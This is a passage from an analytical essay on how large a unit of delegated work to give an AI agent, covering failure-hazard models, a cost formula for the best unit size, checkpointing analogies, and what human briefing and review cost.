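Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model tested. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while the people METR had timed had a value of about 0.37, so their chance of failing dropped much faster after the start of a task. Larger and newer models had lower hazards overall, but *k* showed no clear relation to size. The 2025 data already showed signs of this difference between people and agents. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than a fifth of the time on tasks of 12 hours, whereas a constant hazard would give fewer than one success in 200 at 12 hours.

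In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one.

METR's logistic curve also implies a falling hazard when its slope β is 1 or less. The GPT-5 horizons that tdo quotes imply a slope of about 0.8. The table compares that slope with a constant hazard for the 40-hour project and an agent with a 16-hour horizon. "All units" means every unit succeeds on the first attempt, with no checks in between.

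| Unit length | Units | One unit, constant hazard | All units, constant hazard | One unit, slope 0.8 | All units, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1 | 18% | 18% | 32% | 32% |
| 20 hours | 2 | 42% | 18% | 46% | 21% |
| 10 hours | 4 | 65% | 18% | 59% | 12% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 84% | 18% | 75% | 6% |
| 1 hour | 40 | 96% | 18% | 90% | 2% |

With the shallower curve, one-hour units succeed about 90% of the time instead of 96%, and splitting a task without checking the units makes the whole task much less likely to succeed. The chance that four 10-hour units all succeed is 12%, compared with 32% for a single 40-hour run.

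The reason is easiest to see by dividing the run into ten-hour stretches. If the slope-0.8 curve describes a single run, the agent has a 41% chance of failing in the first stretch. If it survives each stretch, its chance of failing in the next is 23%, then 17%, then 14%. Four fresh agents would each face the 41% chance. This might happen because an agent that is still on track after ten hours has probably understood the job and found an approach that works, while a new agent would have to do both again.

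These figures don't depend much on the choice of falling-hazard curve. A Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6, around which Ord says the models cluster, gives 30% for the single run and 12% for the four units. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fit seven language models better, while METR's curve fit the other seven better. METR also tried both curves and found that they predicted held-out results about equally well.

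The curves give very different horizons at very high success rates. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is 14 minutes under a constant hazard, 3 minutes with METR's curve at slope 0.8, and 50 seconds with the Weibull curve at 0.6. Ord reports that when both curves are fitted to METR's data, the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull than under METR's curve. He leans slightly towards the Weibull but regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at such low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. Anyone who needs 99% success from a unit would do better to count successes on units of that kind, since no formula can yet predict the rate reliably.

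### Easy and hard tasks in one average

Each of these fits compares success rates on short tasks with success rates on different, longer tasks. METR's suite doesn't contain a 40-hour task that agents also attempted as a 10-hour task. The hazard can therefore appear to fall even if it doesn't fall within any single task.

Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy for the agent and half are hard. Its hazard is constant within each type, with a half-life of 48 hours on easy tasks and 7 hours on hard ones. Averaged over both types, it succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks, so METR's method would give it a 16-hour horizon. The table lists the agent's chance of failing in each ten-hour stretch, given that it has not failed earlier.

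| Stretch | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 hours | 13% | 63% | 38% |
| 10 to 20 hours | 13% | 63% | 28% |
| 20 to 30 hours | 13% | 63% | 21% |
| 30 to 40 hours | 13% | 63% | 17% |

The combined hazard falls by more than half, although neither type's hazard changes. Most attempts at hard tasks fail early, so easy tasks make up a growing share of the surviving attempts, 70% after 10 hours and 93% after 30. Statisticians have known about this effect for decades. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) demonstrates it with a medical trial in which half the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk, and warns against reading a group's hazard as the hazard each member faces. Ord raised the same possibility for agents in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

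Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved the footnote's point. A mixture of constant hazards can exactly reproduce any METR-style curve with a slope of 1 or less, and so can a mixture of rising hazards. Even a perfectly measured curve of this type therefore can't show that hazards fall during a task. The same holds for Weibull curves with *k* at or below 1. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and varied only the difficulty, and the usual fit returned a *k* of 0.53, lower than the values that had convinced Ord.

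This matters for splitting because the pieces of one project are not a random sample of tasks. In the two-type example, a 40-hour project that is easy throughout succeeds 56% of the time, whether it is done in a single run or as four 10-hour units. A project that is hard throughout succeeds 2% of the time either way. A manager who can't tell which type the project is should expect a 29% chance of success whether or not they split it. Raising the average 10-hour success rate of 62% to the fourth power gives 15%, which is too low because it treats the four pieces as independent draws from the pool. The drop from 32% to 12% in the earlier table may come from the same mistake.

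Tasks that take humans the same time certainly differ in difficulty. Otherwise it would be hard to explain Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs of the same task mostly all succeed or all fail. But the hazard could also decline over the course of each task, and distinguishing the two effects requires more than one attempt per task.

Zhao uses repeated attempts to test whether the hazard stays constant within each task. If it does, two attempts at a task should both succeed exactly as often as one attempt at a task twice as long. In the two-type example, both attempts at a 10-hour task succeed 44% of the time, and so does one attempt at a 20-hour task. A higher success rate for the pairs than for the single attempts suggests that hazards rise within a task, and a lower rate suggests that they fall. The comparison assumes that attempts at the same task are independent and that the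 mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

Zhao applied the method to METR's published runs and found no support for falling hazards, since no model's 95% interval lay entirely on the falling side in any of the main analyses. For nine of the ten strongest models in the January 2026 data, the interval lay entirely on the rising side. That result is fragile, because the count dropped from nine to zero when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

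### The same steps inside a longer task

Even the method with repeated attempts relies on an assumption that METR's data can't test. A success curve describes the course of a single run only if the first ten hours of a 40-hour task are as hard as a 10-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption directly, on artificial tasks where the early steps could be made identical.

The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it had to multiply the current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. The 24-step version of each problem was the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so any difference in accuracy on those steps had to come from the surrounding context. Zhao used 100 problems, ran each eight times at each length, and specified the main tests in advance.

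Qwen3-8B, a small open model with its reasoning mode on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task stopped there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task went on to step 48. On two more sets of problems, accuracy dropped by between 9.5 and 14 percentage points. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

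In one of these experiments, Qwen3-8B failed more often on the early steps of a long task than on the same steps of a short one, and nearly all of the increase came just before the point where the short task ended. On steps 19 to 24, its failure rate was 1.8% when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued. Counting only completed tasks would have hidden this pattern, because the long tasks would have looked harder overall.

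The longer tasks here have longer lists in the prompt and also require more answers. To separate the two effects, Zhao added prompts that supplied the long lists but asked only for the first 24 values. The longer lists alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 11.5 points. Asking for all 48 values lowered it by another 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and the extra sentence telling the model where to stop seemed to raise it by 3.3 points, for a net loss of 9.5 points in that experiment. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 of the 31.5 points lost, and asking for more values accounted for 11.4.

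The longer lists added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words) to Qwen3-8B's prompt, a small amount for a model that can read tens of thousands. They also led the model to write reasoning about 1.4 times as long, so it isn't clear whether it had trouble finding the right entry or keeping track of a longer chain of thought.

Splitting the task removed the effect. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, the failure rate per block of six steps returned to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in the short task. The constant-hazard formula leaves out this benefit of a fresh start. The benefit depended on someone supplying a correct intermediate value, which in a real project means checking the first unit before starting the second.

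Multiplying digits from a list is very different from running a software project, and both models are far weaker than the ones a team would use at the end of 2026. The experiments show that the assumption can fail, and in which direction, but they don't give a figure that could be applied to a 40-hour unit.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An earlier experiment found that accuracy declined within a run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

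The models' accuracy per step fell as they continued. If it had stayed constant, the chance of a flawless run would follow Ord's model, with length counted in steps instead of hours. At a constant 99% per step, that chance falls below one half at 69 steps, and at 99.5%, at about 138. This small gain in accuracy therefore doubles the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing without error.

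Sinha and colleagues tested whether the falling accuracy came from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's own earlier mistakes in it. They set the share of wrong answers in the history and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat below its starting level even when the history was entirely correct, so length did matter. It fell further as they inserted more errors. Length hardly affected the accuracy of very large models at this scale, but they remained just as prone to follow wrong answers with more wrong answers.

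Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. Qwen3's reasoning versions were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, possibly because they worked out each turn without looking back at their earlier answers. Nearly all current agents reason before answering, so the original finding is a poor guide to how they behave on simple repeated steps. But in Zhao's experiments a year later, Qwen3-8B still did worse on longer lists even when it reasoned. Reasoning also can't help much when later work depends on a wrong earlier result.

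*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) isolated that kind of dependence. A version of Qwen3-8B without reasoning processed a ledger one record at a time and kept a running count of the records. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps when its history was unaltered. Serval then changed the count in the model's history by ten. In all 20 trials, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each message included a reminder of the true count, the model recovered within two steps in all 20 trials.

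The ledger also shows that a single hazard rate can average over different kinds of failure. The count stayed perfect, but the model's errors in recognising records it had seen before rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Part of that increase came from having to remember records from much further back, a harder problem that arises only late in a run.

Stronger models doing more realistic work have similar trouble. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data analyses in which later questions build on earlier results. Mistakes in tracking the state of the analysis over time made up 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi-K2.6. The most common of these mistakes was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong earlier result. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how this happens. An early mistake, such as a missing filter,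 remains in a table or a piece of code. The agent then patches whatever looks odd downstream instead of going back to check the table or code, so the final output can be wrong even when it is entirely consistent.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as being in one of three states: clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond rescue. How long runs survive in this model depends mostly on how often the agent notices and repairs contamination. Agents seem to be bad at this. The paper cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed what they had done wrong, and many runs never got back on track after the first slip. The paper also cautions that hard tasks produce both more first mistakes and more failures, so some failures that seem to result from a first mistake may be due to the task's difficulty.

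When a project is split, a fresh agent doesn't inherit the old conversation, but it does inherit the files. If the first agent leaves duplicated rows in a dataset, the second starts with that error. Splitting a project without checking the files therefore loses the first agent's familiarity with the work and may keep its mistakes.

### Choosing a curve to plan with

For units of moderate length, the choice of curve matters less than the uncertainty in the horizon. An 8-hour unit succeeds 71% of the time under a constant hazard and 64% of the time under METR's curve with a slope of 0.8. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty remaining after the team's 24-unit log.

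The choice of curve matters more for short units. The team should expect 1.7 failures in forty one-hour units with a constant hazard and 3.9 with the shallower curve, so a plan with no slack for repairs could be behind schedule by the end of the first day. The short 80% horizons of recent models support the higher number.

A constant hazard is still the better assumption for comparing ways to split a project. Under that assumption, splitting alone does not change the chance of success, so any calculated advantage has to come from the checks. If a split looks worthwhile under only one of the curves, the evidence is too weak to justify it. It is then sensible to run a few units of each length and count the failures.

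## Choosing a size when checks catch failures

With a constant hazard, splitting a project saves money only because of the checks between units. In the simplest case, a check follows every unit and is always correct. The agent redoes a rejected unit from the start, with the same chance of success each time. A short formula then gives the cheapest unit size.

### The expected cost of a project

*T* is the length of the project, *a* is the cost of agent work per hour of human time, and *c* is the fixed cost per attempt. As before, *u* is the length of a unit and *H* is the agent's 50% horizon.

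An attempt at one unit costs *a*·*u* + *c*, whether it succeeds or fails. It succeeds with probability 2^(−*u*/*H*), so the agent needs 2^(*u*/*H*) attempts on average before one passes, just as a die needs six throws on average to show a six. The project has *T*/*u* units, so its expected cost is

cost = (*T*/*u*) · (*a*·*u* + *c*) · 2^(*u*/*H*)

The first two factors give the cost if nothing fails, and the third multiplies it to allow for retries. For the 40-hour project, with agent work at $10 an hour, $100 per attempt and a 16-hour horizon, the results are:

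| Unit length | Units | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected attempts in all | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | 96% | 41.8 | $4,595 | $150 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 92% | 21.8 | $2,617 | $169 |
| 5 hours | 8 | 81% | 9.9 | $1,490 | $233 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 71% | 7.1 | $1,273 | $308 |
| 10 hours | 4 | 65% | 6.2 | $1,234 | $366 |
| 13 h 20 min | 3 | 56% | 5.3 | $1,247 | $477 |
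| 20 hours | 2 | 42% | 4.8 | $1,427 | $768 |
| 40 hours | 1 | 18% | 5.7 | $2,828 | $2,566 |

If the project is split into one-hour units, it would cost $4,400 without failures, and failures add only $195. A single 40-hour unit costs $500 per attempt, but the agent needs nearly six attempts on average.

The last column shows how much the actual bill typically differs from the expected one. Eight-hour units cost $39 more than 10-hour units on average, but their cost varies less, so a team with a tight budget might reasonably prefer them.

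### The best size and the flat bottom

Two substitutions make the formula easier to solve. Let *C* = *c*/*a*, which expresses the fixed cost in hours of agent work. In the example, $100 buys ten hours. Let τ = *H*/ln 2, or about 1.44 *H*, which is the average time until the first failure when the hazard is constant. For a 16-hour horizon it is 23 hours. The cost per hour of the project is then proportional to

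(1 + *C*/*u*) · e^(*u*/τ)

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives *u*² + *C*·*u* = *C*·τ. The positive solution is the best size:

*u* = ½ · (√(*C*² + 4*C*τ) − *C*)

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, proved the same result for an agent that works in separate steps. They also showed that the cost has a single minimum as task size varies. The best size doesn't depend on the length of the project, and it depends on the two prices only through their ratio.

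For the example, the formula gives 11.0 hours. Forty hours don't divide evenly into 11-hour units, so the practical choice is between three units and four. Four 10-hour units cost $13 less than three longer ones, a difference too small to matter.

The expected cost changes little near the minimum. Units half the best length raise it by 16%, and units twice the best length raise it by 23%. Any length from about six and a half to seventeen and a half hours keeps it within 10% of the minimum. A natural break in the work at nine or twelve hours is therefore a much better place to cut than an arbitrary point at exactly eleven.

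An uncertain horizon also matters less because the cost curve is flat near its minimum. The team's 24-unit log puts the horizon between about 7 and 38 hours. The best size is a little over 6 hours if the horizon is 7 hours, and about 19 if it is 38. Yet four 10-hour units cost only 11% more than the best whole number of units at either end of that range. Predicting the budget is much harder than choosing the size, since the same four units would cost about $2,150 with a 7-hour horizon and $960 with a 38-hour one.

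### When checks or agent work are cheap

If briefing and checking cost little compared with agent work, *C* is much smaller than τ and the best size is close to √(*C*·τ). If a reusable brief and an automatic test suite bring the fixed cost down to $1 per attempt, the best size drops to about an hour and a half and the whole project costs about $455. The agent work would cost $400 without any failures. Roughly half of the extra $55 pays for briefs and checks, and the rest pays for failed attempts.

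In this range, the best unit size grows roughly with the square root of the agent's horizon and of the fixed overhead. Doubling the horizon makes the best unit only about 41% longer, and quadrupling the overhead makes it about twice as long.

At the other extreme, agent work is nearly free and only the number of attempts matters. That number is (*T*/*u*)·e^(*u*/τ), which is smallest when *u* equals τ, or 1.44 times the 50% horizon. A unit of this size succeeds 37% of the time. If agent work cost 10 cents an hour in the example, 20-hour units would fail more than half the time, but two of them would still cost less than four 10-hour units, about $485 compared with $623.

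The best size never exceeds 1.44 *H*, whatever the prices. Beyond that length, retries add more briefs and checks than larger units save. At the limit, a unit takes 2.7 attempts on average, and one in ten takes six or more. These figures will be higher if a failed unit is likely to fail again for the same reason.

Both limits assume a fixed cost per attempt. Suppose instead that checking has no fixed cost and costs *v* dollars for each hour of the unit's human time. The expected cost becomes *T*·(*a* + *v*)·2^(*u*/*H*), which falls as units get shorter. The smallest possible unit then has the lowest expected cost, because checking ten one-hour units costs no more than checking one 10-hour unit and catches errors sooner.

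Most checking costs probably have a fixed part and a part that grows with the length of the unit. Zhao and colleagues showed that the formula for the best size still works if *C* is the fixed part divided by (*a* + *v*). If the $100 for checking a 10-hour unit is a fixed $50 plus $5 per hour, the best size falls from 11 hours to about 7. A team that measures the cost of reviewing only one size of unit can't tell whether that cost is all fixed or partly grows with length.

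### Why a fixed success rate is the wrong target

A delegator might skip the formula and require every unit to have, say, an 80% chance of success. With a 16-hour horizon and a constant hazard, this rule gives units of 5 hours 9 minutes, whatever a check costs. The table compares the rule's expected cost with the minimum, assuming agent work costs $10 an hour and without rounding to a whole number of units.

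| Fixed cost per attempt | Best size | Chance of success at that size | Expected cost | Expected cost under the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.5 hours | 94% | $455 | $510 |
| $10 | 4.3 hours | 83% | $594 | $597 |
| $100 | 11 hours | 62% | $1,230 | $1,471 |
| $1,000 | 19.3 hours | 43% | $5,705 | $10,207 |

The rule happens to be almost exactly right at $10, but it is badly wrong at $1,000. A stricter rule can cost far more. Requiring 99% success in the $100 example limits units to 14 minutes and raises the expected cost to about $17,800.

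These rules wrongly equate the reliability of an attempt with the reliability of the accepted work. With a perfect check, every accepted unit is correct however many attempts it took, so the chance of success per attempt affects the cost and schedule but not the quality of the result.

A required success rate makes more sense where the delegator can't rely on checks and retries. An agent that sends emails to customers or deletes old data may do harm before anyone inspects its work. A deadline can also rule out a second attempt, and some results are so hard to check that a reviewer would accept many of the bad ones. In these cases the delegator has to base the required success rate on how much harm an uncaught failure would do, which the formula above doesn't include.

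### The checkpoint problem in computing

Operators of large computers faced a similar problem decades ago. A program that runs for days can lose all its work if the machine fails, so it periodically saves its state at a checkpoint and restarts from there after a failure. Frequent checkpoints take up time, while rare ones leave more work to repeat. In 1974, Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, showed that the best interval is approximately

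√(2 · time to save · average time between failures)

Young applied this to an IBM installation that took 15 seconds to save and failed every 14.72 hours on average. The best interval between saves was about 21 minutes. Until then, installations had mostly used rules of thumb.

*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) extended the result to machines that fail so often that Young's approximation becomes inaccurate. For a program that takes five minutes to save, the best interval is 117 minutes if failures come every 24 hours on average and 57 minutes if they come every six. When saving takes a very long time, the best interval approaches the average time between failures, which corresponds to the 1.44 *H* limit for agents. Daly's calculations also show that total run time changes little near the best interval. The crudest approximation is off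 by as much as a third but lengthens the run by less than 5%.

Young's formula contains a factor of 2 that the formula for agents lacks. Young assumed that operators notice a failure at once, so a failure loses half an interval of work on average. An agent that goes wrong usually carries on to the end of the unit, and the whole unit is lost. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) analyses the same situation in computing, where corrupted data can go unnoticed until a program verifies it.

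Young's formula, unchanged, would give units of about 21 hours in the example, at a cost 21% above the minimum. Dropping its factor of 2 still gives 15 hours. The square root is accurate only when the fixed cost is small compared with τ, and here they are 10 and 23 hours. The full formula takes hardly any more work to calculate.

If an automatic monitor stopped each failed attempt at its first error, the cheapest plan would use three units and cost about $1,076, roughly 13% less than the best plan without a monitor.

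Extra work that arises only when a unit fails, such as finding out what went wrong, has little effect on the best size. The project is expected to have about 1.8 failures with one-hour units and 2.2 with 10-hour units, so a fixed amount of extra work per failure adds nearly the same total to both plans. Aupy and colleagues found the same for delays in detecting errors, which increase the time lost to each failure but don't change the best interval.

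They also separated checking from saving. When verification takes much less time than a checkpoint, running several verifications between checkpoints reduces wasted time, though beyond some number they take more time than they save. For agents, this suggests running a quick test suite in the middle of a 10-hour unit without ending the unit or writing a new brief.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much a cheap extra check can change the best size. They considered a long chain of steps with a 5% error rate and a perfect check that cost as much as two model calls. With that check alone, the best interval between checks was about five steps. They then added a cheaper check after every step, which missed 1% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones. This lengthened the best interval between the expensive checks to 51 steps and cut the total cost by 22%.

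### Testing the formula on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested their version of the formula on GPT-6 Astra. The model had to carry a number through 16 steps, each time multiplying it by one constant, adding another and keeping the last 16 digits. An error at any step made the final answer wrong. In calibration runs the model got 4.9% of steps wrong, which corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 14 steps.

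In the experiment, a program checked the work after every *k* steps and, if it found an error, sent the model back to the last accepted number. The program made no mistakes. Zhao and colleagues counted each check as equivalent to a set number of model calls, and used three different values for that number. Before running the test, they predicted which *k* would use the fewest calls in total at each value.

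| Price of a check, in model calls | Best interval by the formula | Forecast best among those tested | Measured best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 steps | 4 steps | 4 steps |
| 4 | 7.1 steps | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| 16 | 11.6 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps |

The forecasts were right in all three cases, but the last, where a check counts as 16 model calls, is weaker evidence than it seems. The formula gives almost identical totals for 8-step and 16-step intervals, about 71.7 and 71.5 model calls, so a little luck could have decided which interval needed fewer. The predicted numbers of attempts are a more demanding test. For segments of 1, 4 and 16 steps, Zhao and colleagues forecast 1.051, 1.222 and 2.230 attempts and measured 1.049, 1.208 and 2.083.

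They then compared whole strategies on 100 new chains each, including running without checks, taking a vote among repeated answers, checking each step, and checking a segment and redoing it if necessary. The target was a failure rate of at most 10%. Each check counted as 0.874 of a model call, based on the tokens the model used when it judged answers itself. Using a rule fixed in advance, they chose to check every four steps. Of the strategies that met the target, this one used the fewest calls, with one failure in 100 chains and an average equivalent to 25.2 model calls, exactly as forecast. In a separate test, 51 of 100 unchecked chains succeeded.

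The formula worked even though one of its assumptions, that errors are independent and occur at a single rate, was false. Error rates varied sharply from one number in the chain to another. Zhao and colleagues proved that if the hazard stays within limits, the average cost does too, even when errors aren't independent. For example, if the hazard in the 40-hour project always stays between the rates implied by a 12-hour and a 24-hour horizon, four 10-hour units would cost between $1,068 and $1,425 on average. But the hazard must stay within those limits on every retry too, and an agent that keeps making the same mistake would push it above the upper one.

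The experiment's conditions were close to ideal for the formula. The steps were short and equally long, a program had the right answer, and the next step needed only the accepted number. The experiment supports the arithmetic, but it can't show how well the formula works for 10-hour units of research.

A second experiment used chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each answer fed into the next. GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer in 65 of 70 chains when given a whole chain in one call, using 1,311 input tokens per chain. It got all 70 right when it worked one problem at a time with a check after each, but used 3,217 input tokens per chain. If there had been a perfect check of the final answer that took little compute, and retries were independent, redoing the failed chains whole would have needed only about 1,410 input tokens per chain. When a model rarely fails at the whole job,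 splitting the job into 16 pieces can use far more tokens than redoing the few failures.

### A million units of one step each

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) made the units as small as possible in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave their system, MAKER, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The puzzle requires moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have made the run fail.

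Each move in the puzzle was a separate task. An agent received the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The agents used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. For each move, several agents answered independently until one answer led every other by three votes. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these faults were often signs of confusion. It completed the puzzle without an error.

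Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per unit, because votes are useful only if answers match, and a longer sequence of moves is more likely to contain a mistake. At an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the cost per step of a usable vote is only about 10% higher with 100 steps per unit than with one, but about 22,000 times as high with 10,000.

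This favours tiny units mainly because the calculation has no fixed cost. The cost of an answer is proportional to its number of steps, and a program compares the votes for almost nothing. As with proportional checking costs, the best unit can therefore shrink to a single step.

The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and knew in advance what counted as a step. Each move had one correct answer, so a program could check whether two votes agreed. The next agent needed to know only the position of the disks. Errors also rarely coincided. In two independent runs over 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

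Few of these conditions hold in a research project. Two good analyses of the same dataset may differ in code, wording and choice of method, so counting identical answers would reject both. Nobody knows at the start how many steps the project will have, and choosing the next step is often the hardest part. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tests execution and not insight, and that some important problems may be hard to divide this way. They also concede that a short program could solve the puzzle. An agent asked to write that program would need one small unit of work instead of a million.

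### How the assumptions affect the best size

Real projects violate the formula's simplifying assumptions, some of which make the calculated task size too large and others too small.

| Assumption | What may happen instead | Best units are then |
|---|---|---|
| Checks catch every failure | A check accepts some bad work | Shorter |
| Retries are independent | A unit that failed once tends to fail again | Shorter |
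| The fixed cost is the same for every length | Reviewing takes longer for longer units | Shorter |
| The hazard is constant | The hazard falls as the agent gets further into a task | Longer |
| A fresh agent loses nothing at a handoff | It has to relearn what the last agent knew | Longer |
| The agent redoes a failed unit whole | A reviewer can keep the good part | Longer |

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) drops the last of these assumptions. In its model, a person who finds something wrong at a check looks for the first bad step and corrects it, and the agent redoes only the steps after it. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks that takes the least of the person's time. Keeping the steps before the error means that a failure in a long unit wastes less work, but finding the first bad step takes longer than simply rejecting the unit.

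A hazard can also vary irregularly between parts of a project, in which case equal units are no longer best. *Sherlock* (2025) identifies the steps of an agent's workflow where errors are most likely and checks only those, returning to the last verified output when a check fails. Accuracy was 18.3% higher on average than without any checks. A team could similarly use shorter units around the parts of a project that have gone wrong before.

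The evidence about falling hazards has two interpretations, which change the best size in opposite directions. Under the first, the hazard really falls within each task, following METR's curve with a slope of 0.8. Three units of 13 hours 20 minutes are then cheapest, at $1,305. A single 40-hour unit costs $1,541, about half of what it costs with a constant hazard.

Now suppose the hazard only appears to fall because easy and hard projects are mixed together. In the earlier example, half the projects had a horizon of 48 hours and half had a horizon of 7 hours. If the manager can't tell which kind this project is, the best choice is five 8-hour units, at an expected cost of $1,499. Long units are risky here because a hard project keeps failing when retried, and the average success rate doesn't reflect how expensive those retries are.

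The best number of units is therefore three under one interpretation and five under the other. Four 10-hour units cost $1,349 under the first and $1,539 under the second, each within 4% of the best plan, so the team can first divide the work before settling the dispute about hazards.

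## What briefs and checks cost, and what checks miss

The formula for the best unit size uses a fixed cost per attempt, $100 in the example, and assumes that checks catch every failure. Studies of people working with agents suggest that $100 is plausible for a unit of several hours, though probably low. The assumption about checks is much less accurate, because automatic tests accept a good deal of work that a careful reviewer would send back. Smaller units help little with this unless they are also easier to check.

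### Time spent on briefs

Few studies measure how long it takes just to write a brief, partly because developers seldom write a complete one. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in two AI code editors, in which developers rarely specified a task at the start and refined their requests as they went. Briefing and checking then happen in the same conversation, and its length depends on the tool as well as the task. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of messages. The median session that produced one in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained a single human prompt.

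People who run several agents at once are also hard to time. METR (2026) considers its measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who do this.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of coding agents at one company, asked staff where they had lost time. Of 67 substantive answers, 49% named wrong or poor output, the most common complaint, while 21% named prompting, supplying context and steering, and 18% named verifying the output. These are shares of answers, not hours, but they give no reason to think that briefing takes much less time than checking.

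METR has paid developers in its studies between $50 and $150 an hour. At those rates, the example's $100 buys between 40 minutes and two hours of a person's time. In that time, the person has to explain a 10-hour unit of work to a newcomer, read the result and decide whether to accept it.

### Time spent on reviews

The best figure for how long review takes comes from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from many occupations. *GDPval* (2025) models an expert who asks an AI for a draft, reviews it, asks again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task alone if no draft is good enough. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of the tasks and 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to review a draft. GPT-5 produces the draft in about four and a half minutes, so the expert's work takes up nearly all the time.

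The 109 minutes graders took to score the drafts cost between $91 and $272 at METR's rates, not including the cost of writing a brief. Graders don't have to answer for the result, so a reviewer who does might well take longer.

An older METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), found a much lower figure. Developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, although 75% said they read every line of it. But they worked alongside the tool throughout and kept less than 44% of what it generated, which is different from judging a finished 10-hour unit.

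Material nobody asked for can also add to review time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta of a system that wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who saw the patches spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. When the team collapsed the patches on the reviewers' screens, the increase disappeared. A brief can likewise tell the agent to keep optional extras out of the main result.

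### The fixed part and the part that grows

If review always took 27% of the human time, a 10-hour unit would need 2.7 hours of review, or $135 to $405. The effect on the best size depends on how the review cost varies with task length. A fixed cost of $300 per attempt would raise the best size from 11 hours to about 15, while a cost proportional to length would make the smallest possible units the cheapest. GDPval's average is consistent with both cases.

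Some of the work of checking clearly grows with the size of an agent's change. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) studies pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before merging them. Larger ones tend to get more comments and reviews, while size is less strongly related to the time until merging.

A pull request may merge quickly because nobody looked at it closely, rather than because it was easy to review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's. But according to studies cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), many AI-written pull requests get no review at all, and reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

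Another part of the work of checking comes from the project around the change. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named existing code outside the change, and the odds of this rose by 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project. Human pull requests showed a similar pattern. The study counted comments, not review time, so it is only indirect evidence, but it fits the common experience that a ten-line change to a large system requires knowing the system. Reviewers have to build up that knowledge again for each unit, unless the same person reviews several in a row.

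More units also mean more to keep track of. In the developer survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of respondents rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, and 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents.

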